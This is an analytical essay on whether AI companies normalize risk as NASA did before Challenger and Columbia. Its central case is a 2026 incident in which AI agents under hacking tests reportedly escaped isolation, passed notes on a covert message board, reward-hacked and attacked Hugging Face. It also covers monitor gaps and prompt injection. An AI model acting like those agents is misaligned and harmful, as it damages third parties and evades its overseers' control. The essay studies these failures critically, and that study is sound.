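There is less evidence for incrementalism. Coxon specialized in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and a friend once tried to convince him to leave it because it could be dangerous. He stayed, and remembers thinking of those years as "the warm-up to actual crunchtime." Someone who always expects the danger to come later can keep working on each new model, and may find after several years that he has helped build the dangerous one. But the early models were less dangerous, so continuing to work on them may have been reasonable each time, and Coxon did eventually stop.

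Of the possible explanations, compromise has the most support. Coxon says that people at Anthropic accept a terrible risk because they expect others to handle it worse, and Anthropic makes a similar argument in its public statements. But applicants can make that compromise before they apply. If they do, Anthropic is selecting people who already accept the lesser evil, and the job only lets them act on that view. Coxon, still undecided himself, told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

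### Separating persuasion from selection

A company could find out which route matters most by surveying the same people repeatedly. Imagine 100 new hires, 60 of whom believe the race story. A year later, 20 have left, and 60 of the remaining 80 believe it. Agreement has risen from 60% to 75%, but at least two histories produce those numbers:

- All 20 leavers were doubters, and nobody changed their mind.
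- The leavers were 12 believers and 8 doubters, and 12 of the remaining 32 doubters came to believe the story.

An annual survey of current employees would give the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would have to survey the same people when they accept the job, after a month, after a year, and when they leave.

An outside organization should run the survey and not show the employer individual answers. The organization should ask separately about each claim in the race story, and about how much danger would be acceptable as a result. A list experiment would help detect doubters who stay silent.

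The survey would also need a comparison group, because news changes people's minds too. Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that Coxon's posts alone reached more than 100 million people overnight. People who received an offer but worked elsewhere could serve as that group. If agreement rose by 15 percentage points among those who joined and by 10 among those who didn't, the job might account for only 5 points. Even with 200 people in each group, and about one in six changing their answer, the margin of error would be roughly 8 points, so an effect that small would be hard to detect. The two groups may also have differed from the start.

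Researchers could also ask questions with checkable answers, such as how many months separate the company's best model from a rival's. New hires whose answers become more accurate over the year are learning something about the competition, while those who only become more certain have probably learned the race story from their colleagues.

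## Did normalization contribute to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the hosting company Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and the tests continued. The incident is therefore a fair test of whether people at an AI company got used to a danger as NASA got used to damaged seals. However, there is much less evidence than Vaughan had about NASA, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI.

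### What staff saw and what they did

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all download software from one internal server, and they began using it as a message board to leave notes for each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26.

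| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing that OpenAI has described | Training and testing |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | The test |
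| July 5 | The server had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Hacking tests, from July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and the next day linked the agents to the attack | |

The main attack ran from July 11 to July 13, two weeks after on-call staff let the June test continue. OpenAI did not know about it until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

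Outsiders have checked the agents' behavior more closely than the staff's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand agent transcripts, but they concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the sightings in May and June. That account is believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, so the greater worry is what OpenAI may have left out or not yet found.

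OpenAI had missed at least some of the agents' activity at the time. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the site from May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign." But if nobody at OpenAI noticed it in May, it shows poor detection rather than normalization, because people can't get used to a warning sign they haven't seen.

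### The message board that came back

The responders on July 5 treated the problem as a break-in and dealt with it quickly. They closed the route the agents had used to gain control, and OpenAI told the server's developer about the flaw the next day. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a side effect.

The rebuilt server came online early on July 6. Agents were reaching the internet through it again within 47 hours and had started a new message board within 63 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, or roughly nine a minute. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

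In *What Happened*, the commentator thezvi objects that OpenAI kept training the models that had trained with the first board. OpenAI's own account partly supports him. The agents that started the second board came from a model trained while the first was in use, and deleting the messages did not undo that training.

Clearing the board might have been a deliberate first step if the people in charge had known about it. OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of agents communicating were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again eight days before the server incident.

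Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but the people who decided what to do in July apparently did not. This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, where the warning about cold weather never reached the top-level review. News of the message board seems not to have reached those decision-makers either. When WIRED asked why, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

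If Stuckey is right, the leaders who let testing resume on July 7 didn't know that agents were passing notes, so they had not grown comfortable with it. Normalization could still explain why the people who did know tolerated it.

### Vaughan's five steps

OpenAI's sequence matches the beginning of Vaughan's cycle better than the end.

| Vaughan's step | At OpenAI | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signal of danger appears | Staff saw agents break their isolation in May, June and July | Documented by OpenAI |
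| Officials acknowledge it | Responders investigated in June and opened a security incident in July | Documented for June and July, missing for May |
| Engineers review the evidence | Responders traced the activity to its source, but no analysis of why it was safe to continue has become public | Investigation documented, safety analysis missing |
| Officials accept the risk | On-call staff let the June test run, and OpenAI restarted tests in July. Executives reportedly put the schedule ahead of better monitoring | Decisions to continue documented, knowing acceptance claimed |
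| Nothing terrible happens, which supports the next acceptance | The server kept working for another week after June 27, but nobody is known to have taken that as reassurance | Missing |

The signals were serious because OpenAI's designers expected no messages between these agents and no unauthorized internet access, just as NASA's had expected no erosion of the seals. OpenAI departed from its own standard when it continued after May, and Vaughan's definition requires such a departure.

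The June 27 decision is the best candidate for normalization. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack something, so an alarm during the test can look like proof that the test is working. Staff could then dismiss it as easily as the warehouse crew dismissed the leak alarm.

The agents' cheating was also familiar. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend, and OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem in all the leading language models. Most cases are minor, such as finding an answer on a public website. Staff who saw agents sharing answers may have treated it as another routine case, as NASA's reviewers did with damage inside their "experience base."

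That is a guess about what the on-call staff were thinking. They may have judged the alert on its own, under a rule that left the decision to stop a test to someone else. OpenAI has since told responders to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so the default in June was evidently to continue.

The missing fifth step matters most, because it distinguishes normalization from a series of unconnected mistakes. At OpenAI, only about 40 days passed between the first sighting and the server incident. The people handling the server incident did not know about the first sighting, so they could not have treated it as a precedent.

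The gradual worsening that OpenAI found was in its models' behavior. When staff later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack, they found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and been rewarded for it. Staff who learned this only afterwards can't have been adjusting their standards to it.

Internal records from June 27 could show how the on-call staff reasoned. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence after the attack, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, according to WIRED. If investigators obtain messages in which staff dismissed the June alert because earlier ones had come to nothing, those messages would supply much of the missing evidence that normalization contributed to the incident.

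### The warning that reached executives

The leaders responding to the July incident may not have known about the message board, but top executives had received a more general warning. On September 29, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed them months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (the article appears in full in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

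They also said that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that OpenAI had dismissed them or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company is committed to safety and takes any report or concern seriously. He said it has internal channels for such reports and has slowed some development to strengthen security, but recognized "a need to move faster." In the published reply, he did not say whether executives had answered the emails as the employees described.

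The Times saw the employees' messages, so they almost certainly gave a warning. It is less clear from the article whether its reporters also saw the executives' replies, and it gives no dates more exact than "months before." The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article acknowledges.

Warnings look more impressive after an accident because reporters look for the ones that came true. Suppose employees of a large company send 40 independent warnings a year, each with a 5% chance of coming true. Executives can't stop work for all 40, yet the chance that at least one comes true is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87).

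But this concern was quite specific, and monitoring is what failed. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior after studying the incident. Even so, the employees seem to have been worried about the right thing.

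In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) treats the emails as proof that a greedy company knowingly made a bad choice, and he compares the case with the Ford Pinto. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because Lee and Ermann concluded that nobody at Ford had decided to sell an unsafe car. An amoral calculator would also have weighed the danger. In their reported reply, the executives mentioned the benefit of releasing on time but gave no sign of how likely they thought an accident was or how bad it would be.

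They may have made a narrower choice. They knew employees considered the monitoring inadequate and decided that improving it was not worth a delay. Nothing public shows that they knew agents were escaping their isolation, and if the emails came before late May, no employee had yet reported seeing it. This still fits Perrow's view of Challenger, in which managers overrule people who see the danger, better than Vaughan's, because the employees had not normalized the risk.

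### Was it a deadline or a race?

The executives' reported reason is a release deadline. That is production pressure but not race framing, which also requires a more reckless rival. Mulloy was worried about the schedule without any such rival when he complained about waiting until April to launch Challenger.

OpenAI may well have set its deadline because of commercial rivals. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told the Times that OpenAI seemed "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure." But he is an outsider giving his impression, and wanting to beat a competitor is different from believing that the competitor is dangerous. Marcus's subtitle is "They raced ahead, anyway," where "raced" means little more than "hurried." No OpenAI manager or employee in these accounts justifies a decision about the tests by saying that a careless rival would otherwise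 get ahead.

Even the deadline has an uncertain connection to the attack. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch depended directly on its finishing ExploitGym. Deadline pressure might still have led OpenAI to monitor all its tests less closely than it should have. In that case, the deadline would have contributed months earlier, when executives set priorities, rather than when on-call staff looked at the alert.

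David Robinson's account of leaving OpenAI adds some support for the idea that launches set the pace of work there. He worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In October 2026, he published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken." The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

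Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thinks this approach guarantees failures and cites the Hugging Face attack as one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to learn instead from nuclear engineering and aviation, where people plan for failures before they happen. He thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found that nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

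Iterative deployment resembles Vaughan's cycle because a release that causes no visible harm becomes an argument for the next one. It also resembles how people improve most software, and companies find problems after release that they would have missed in a laboratory. Robinson's point is that the approach is much harder to defend when one failure could be irreversible.

He saw many launches from the inside, so he is a good witness to how hurried they were, but his account bears less directly on the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test rather than a release. His published complaints are about speed and overconfidence, which can both occur without a belief that a rival would behave worse. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." It did both after the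 attack, but its reply didn't address why staff let the tests continue in June.

### An unsolved problem or ordinary negligence?

Perhaps nobody knew how to prevent an attack like this. There is no clear solution to reward hacking, and several of the software flaws the agents used were previously unknown. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Other companies have also lost control of tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing, and the Times also names Google.

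The tasks show how hard the problem was. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one ((0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47). OpenAI could have dropped the unsolved tasks, since ExploitGym's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. But some of the unsolved tasks might be solvable only by a more dangerous model, and the purpose of the test was to find such models.

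Still, OpenAI's staff could have switched off a test without first solving the problem of agents cheating, just as NASA could have waited for a warmer day to launch without designing a better joint. The unsolved problem explains why the agents misbehaved much better than it explains why people who had noticed the misbehavior let it continue.

Ordinary negligence explains more of the incident than normalization does. WIRED reports that OpenAI hadn't put in place long-established security and isolation measures that might have prevented the attack. Its security was also weak in areas unrelated to AI testing. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read employees' Slack messages. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths but later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Security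 problems throughout the company would explain the incident without a separate theory about how staff got used to AI agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who refused OpenAI's exit terms, told the Times that the incident was in some sense specific to OpenAI because its security was so bad, though he thought other AI companies were not much better.

A company can become negligent by getting used to small lapses, so negligence and normalization can occur together. But only normalization requires that the company once did better. OpenAI had mostly monitored models' reasoning when staff used AI for programming, and much less during research tests. As far as the public record shows, it had never monitored those tests more strictly. Its failure to set a standard for them was a serious fault, but it was not the normalization Vaughan described.

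Isolation is different, because OpenAI had set that standard and its staff saw agents break it. The responders in July did not treat the violation as normal, since they shut down the server, even if they misunderstood what had been happening on it. But the team that saw the message board in late May and the on-call staff who learned of it on June 27 may have come to see agents breaking out as part of the job, or assumed that someone more senior already knew.

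## Are AI companies normalizing a risk or knowingly taking one?

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe, whereas leaders of AI companies say publicly that their own work could end in catastrophe. This difference is the strongest objection to comparing AI companies with NASA, because people who keep warning of a danger can hardly have stopped noticing it.

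In September 2026, the announcements were unusually blunt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage, but that a more capable group with the same faults "could have caused catastrophic damage." He worried that such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That month, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction," as Nolan reports. Marks added that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, Anthropic differs from NASA, where the warning about cold weather never reached the top-level review. However, Marks was writing only for himself, and this is one employee's impression.

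Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes some critics' view that the warnings are a way to promote the companies. He replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in AI. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that nobody invented the warnings to raise a share price, but not that the warnings still affect what the companies do, since something a person has repeated for ten years can become a habit.

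The objection is weaker than it looks because the warnings are mostly about future systems, while the decisions are about current ones. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself, not about present models. Someone can therefore fear AI development as a whole and still sincerely believe each release is safe.

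If the 10% were spread evenly over 20 releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.5% (1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.005), half the roughly 1% chance of losing a shuttle that NASA's working engineers gave Feynman. If the danger is concentrated in later systems, as Hubinger expects, the early releases would look even safer. Reviewers could get used to small increases in danger even while everyone at the company agrees that the eventual result is frightening.

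### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that AI companies are gradually normalizing risk as NASA did. They compare the companies with NASA before the Challenger disaster, with Three Mile Island, where a nuclear reactor partly melted down in 1979, and with Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and 2019. They look for four mechanisms that earlier research linked to normalized deviance.

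| Mechanism | An example from the accidents | Their evidence from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one after Airbus announced a competitor | Companies compete to be first, and so do the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
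| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally, so people who could have acted never heard of them | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, and outsiders lack the expertise to check them |

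Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes. They also consider AI companies to be in a worse position than the organizations in earlier cases, where the mechanisms "appeared singly", because AI companies face them together. That contrast is doubtful, since their own account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance, and Vaughan found structural secrecy there too.

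The evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. Production pressure is easy to document. Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who want caution now have the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before the launch, but three of the four works they cite as support were published between 2014 and 2018, before Anthropic existed. The evidence about NASA was testimony from people who had been on the call that night. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is the reported reply of OpenAI's executives to employees who had warned them about monitoring.

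They cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of false assurance. The attack shows that agents can escape their isolation, but not that anyone at OpenAI had become less careful because earlier agents hadn't escaped. The message board that OpenAI's July responders didn't know about is a better example of structural secrecy than the resignations.

The evidence of weak oversight is strong, but "erosion" is the wrong word for it because the rules for AI hardly exist yet and have had little chance to erode. Over decades of dealing with Boeing, the aviation regulator came to trust the company instead of checking its work. AI companies have never had a regulator like that, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call the oversight of AI "embryonic."

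They acknowledge that although the conditions they describe are consistent with normalization, "consistency is not proof." The full record of a drift exists only after the accident. Until then, resignations and rewritten safety policies could equally come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and the proposed test of policy revisions hasn't settled the matter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all four mechanisms appear at 95% of companies that are normalizing a risk and at 80% of companies that are learning well. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be doing either, and then found all four mechanisms there, should raise the chance of normalization from 50% to only 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54). The real percentage among companies that are learning well may well be high, since Barkett and colleagues cite the review of 33 studies, which found such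 dynamics in every industry it covered.

They also admit that, while an engineer can measure the damage to a rubber seal, it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning at all. They argue that this makes the danger greater, because people can't correct a problem they can't see. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if both visible warnings and the absence of warnings count as evidence for it.

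They also acknowledge that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that for some companies, talking about safety is part of the brand. They argue that awareness doesn't prevent normalization while the structures that produce it remain, but concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically." The argument is also incomplete. In Vaughan's account, careful people approved the launches because they mistakenly believed they were safe. If AI staff don't believe their releases are safe, something else has to explain why they approve them.

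### Software that worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger used Vaughan's term in 2025 for a much narrower problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his complaint that companies treat the output of AI models "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe." Models don't always follow instructions, and an attacker can hide new instructions in an email or web page that a model reads (prompt injection). Yet companies let models take more and more actions without a person checking, because "it worked last time."

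Someone whose AI assistant drafts her email replies might approve every message for a month, find no mistakes, and switch off the approval step. If nobody attacked her during that month, she would have learned almost nothing about how the assistant would behave in an attack. NASA's safe shuttle flights were better evidence, because the hazard, hot gas reaching the seals, didn't depend on an attacker.

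Rehberger's example fits Vaughan's theory more closely than the race does. Security engineers already had a rule against letting untrusted text trigger important actions, so there was a standard to deviate from. Competition isn't needed to explain why a person stops checking an assistant that has never failed. The companies also seem to think their products are safe enough, which fits the theory but means the example explains little about people who expect a catastrophe and keep working.

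### No standard to deviate from

Barkett and colleagues write that practices that would count as deviant in a mature industry "simply become the standard" in AI. A critic could reply that these practices aren't deviant in AI, because the industry never had a standard to deviate from.

The critic would be right about standards from other industries. Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, says that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes this as a sign of how much is missing. It may be a serious failing, but OpenAI didn't drift from aviation's practices, because it had never adopted them.

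But AI companies do have standards of their own. OpenAI required its hacking tests to be isolated, and the published safety frameworks contain other standards. Even an old expectation can serve as a rough baseline for judging what has changed. Coxon said that models recognizing when someone is testing them had once seemed like science fiction and were now a routine part of the work, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. However, an expectation is weaker than a rule, and something can become routine just by happening often. If a company had written down in 2023 what it would do on finding such a model, an outsider could now compare that plan with what the company did.

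The danger a company accepts can also rise while its practices stay the same. In a response to Robinson that thezvi also quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that safety practices that worked for the models of 2025 are no longer enough. Similarly, if a warehouse doubled the ammonia in its pipes and kept its old evacuation plan, the crew would be in more danger even though nobody had broken or loosened a rule. Achiam was asking companies to do more, so he, at least, had not come to see the increased danger as normal.

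### Accidents chosen because they happened

Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but they accept that such cases can show how drift works and not how often it ends in failure.

Suppose 1,000 organizations drift and 10 of them have a disaster. A researcher who studies those 10 will find drift every time, although 99% of the drifting organizations had no disaster. She would find the same thing if 500 of the 1,000 had a disaster. To tell these situations apart, she would have to pick organizations before anyone knew their outcomes, and include some that did not drift. The paper's claim that AI companies are "predisposed to drift toward failure" is therefore stronger than three accidents can support.

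This problem affects predictions much more than diagnoses. NASA had already normalized damage to the seals before Challenger launched, and that would be true even if managers had waited for a warm day and the crew had come home. Whether AI companies are normalizing a risk likewise depends on what their staff notice and how they decide, so answering the question doesn't require a disaster.

### Three readings

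People who know about a danger can respond to it in different ways. At the warehouse, three supervisors might all keep the crew loading while the alarm sounds.

| Reading | What the supervisor does | Evidence that would favor it in an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization: people stop noticing the danger | No longer registers the alarm | Low private estimates of the danger, reviews that file odd behavior under "expected," and real surprise after an accident |
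| Open gamble: people notice the danger and judge it worth taking | Estimates a 2% chance of a real leak, decides that the delivery matters more, and buys masks | Written estimates, a comparison with the alternatives, a stopping point fixed in advance, and plans that change when the estimates do |
| Normalization of an acknowledged danger: people still state it, but it no longer affects decisions | Opens every shift with a sincere talk about ammonia, then keeps the same schedule whatever the alarm does | High private estimates that nobody mentions when approving a release, and stopping points that move when the company reaches them |

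Plain normalization seems more likely at OpenAI than at Anthropic, though Robinson and Coxon may both be describing ordinary overconfidence at OpenAI. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, Robinson wrote that safety work in OpenAI's culture begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise." Coxon thought many of his colleagues there had never grasped what was at stake, in which case they can't have stopped noticing the danger.

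At Anthropic, it is more plausible that the company is knowingly taking a risk than normalizing one, and Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble." In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it is wrong to think of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers can make the risk very small by choosing well. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but until developers have made those choices, they are still exposing people to whatever risk remains.

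In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop." A company that knowingly takes a risk should state a condition for stopping, as he does, but his is very hard to meet. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, and even that doesn't meet the condition, because safe AI could still be possible. Read literally, the condition would let the company continue with a 5% chance of success.

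There are also signs that people acknowledge a danger and then set it aside. In his resignation posts, Coxon asked researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway.'" In a post that thezvi quotes, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objects to companies releasing products with "already-known" flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. Researchers could test this using the safety reports that accompany new models, by counting how often a flaw described in a draft report delayed or changed the release. If it almost never did, the company would be documenting dangers without acting on them.

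The events of 2026 count partly against this reading. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was speeding up AI research. Sam Altman agreed with him that "we need to pace the frontier," according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. OpenAI had already paused some training. These responses to new information suggest that the danger still mattered to the companies' leaders.

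It is less clear how much their plans changed. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own in September was giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That makes the company easier to check but doesn't slow it down. He announced further voluntary steps in November. Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month and a half after the attack.

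But a company that continues after bad news hasn't necessarily stopped caring about the risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it leads and 20% if its rival leads. If it cares only about avoiding catastrophe, it keeps going. Then everyone learns that AI is harder to control than they had thought, and the chances rise to 20% and 30%. The company is much more frightened, but it has the same reason to stay ahead, because it still believes that leading lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

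A better test is how a company responds to news of its own carelessness. If it learns that its security is poor, the chance of catastrophe if it leads might rise to 35%, while the chance if its rival leads stays at 30%. A company that had really been comparing the two risks would then fix its security or give up the lead. The Hugging Face attack was partly news of this kind for OpenAI, which responded with pauses and stricter monitoring, as a company knowingly taking a risk would.

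The comparison depends on the company's own figure for its rival, which the company can't easily check. A claim that a rival is careless may be true even if it comforts the people who make it.

One company can also contain all three kinds of people. From conversations with staff, thezvi has the impression that Anthropic's technical employees mostly understand the danger, while much of the rest of the company expects to muddle through because it is better run than its competitors.

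### Responsibility

How much to blame people for a risk depends partly on whether they normalized it or took it knowingly. If staff have stopped noticing a danger, they are at fault only to the extent that they should have noticed it. More of the responsibility then falls on the people who designed the reviews, set the deadlines, or received warnings and did not pass them on.

In an open gamble, the people who decide are responsible for a deliberate choice, so they have to defend their estimate of the danger, their view of the rival, and their right to expose people to a risk they never agreed to. The defense could succeed if the rival really is close and worse. Warning the public helps because it lets governments respond, but it does not secure the public's consent.

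People who state a danger and then ignore it can't defend themselves by saying they didn't know about it, or by pointing to a record of having weighed it against anything. This looks like the worst of the three positions, although it may not feel that way to them, since an employee who has signed a letter or spoken up in a meeting may think he has done his part.

Many legal systems also treat knowingly taking an unjustified risk, usually called recklessness, as worse than failing to notice one. Amodei himself calls building AI too fast "reckless." Each public warning makes it harder for a company to claim later that it was unaware of the risk.

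That creates an awkward incentive to avoid discussing catastrophe, because a company that never discussed it would seem less guilty than one that did. So anyone assigning blame would have to ask why a company didn't know. An executive who skips a test because he fears the result has a much weaker excuse than Thiokol's engineers, who studied the damaged seals for years and misjudged them.

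## What stops normalization once it has begun?

After Challenger, NASA tried to stop normalization by reorganizing the shuttle program and setting up a headquarters office to monitor safety independently. Seventeen years later, on February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Shuttles had been losing foam for years, and NASA had come to accept it much as it had accepted damage to the seals.

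In a chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had normalized the technical problem behind each accident in the same way and had never fixed the organizational causes of the first. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it isn't independent support for her theory, but it records in detail how a safety reform can wear off.

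### How the first reform wore off

The designers had expected no foam to hit the shuttle, but some may have come off on every flight. NASA already budgeted for replacing damaged heat-resistant tiles between missions, so engineers came to treat foam strikes as another maintenance problem.

One change after Challenger made normalization easier. NASA began calling a problem "in-family" if it fell within past experience, so that staff could concentrate on the "out-of-family" problems that didn't. Foam strikes had happened before, so they were in-family and got less attention. The new label made official the same "experience base" reasoning that had kept Challenger flying.

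In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers allowed one more flight before a fix was due, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's mission.

By then, 87 missions had flown safely since Challenger. By the 5% convention used earlier for Challenger's record, that run could not rule out a 3.4% chance of disaster per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/87) ≈ 0.034). Most of those flights provided little evidence about the danger that destroyed Columbia. The foam that hit its wing came from the left bipod ramp, near the struts that join the shuttle to its tank. Foam came off that ramp on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. If that rate held for all 87 missions, only about nine of them tested whether a shuttle could survive losing foam there. Nine safe flights cannot rule out a 28% chance of disaster each time the ramp loses foam (1 − 0.05^(1/9)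 ≈ 0.28).

The new safety arrangements had also weakened. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that headquarters set policy and gave advice, but the shuttle program decided how much safety work to buy from the people who were supposed to check the program. NASA cut safety staff when it needed to save money. One manager in Houston held overlapping safety jobs for the space center, the shuttle program and headquarters, so he was supposed to assess his own work independently. Nobody had thought to call a safety representative for the Challenger teleconference in 1986, and although safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam in 2003, they just listened and agreed.

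Engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without seeing the damage. As on the night before the Challenger launch, the people urging caution had to prove the danger was real. The Board imagined a manager making the opposite demand: "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

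NASA halted shuttle launches, sometimes for months, after it found wiring faults and cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle. It never halted them over foam, because reviewers had classified foam as a maintenance issue. An organization can therefore respond well to some dangers while it gets used to another.

The Board attributes the relapse mostly to money and fading memory. After an accident, safety gets extra staff and attention, taken from other goals. When the shock passes, outside pressure pushes the organization back toward schedules and costs. The Board expected this to happen again after Columbia, warning that NASA's new energy "will inevitably dissipate over time."

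### An authority with no schedule to keep

Because vigilance fades, the Board wanted a structure that would depend on it less. It recommended a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's safety requirements and would alone have the power to grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, look for trends, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

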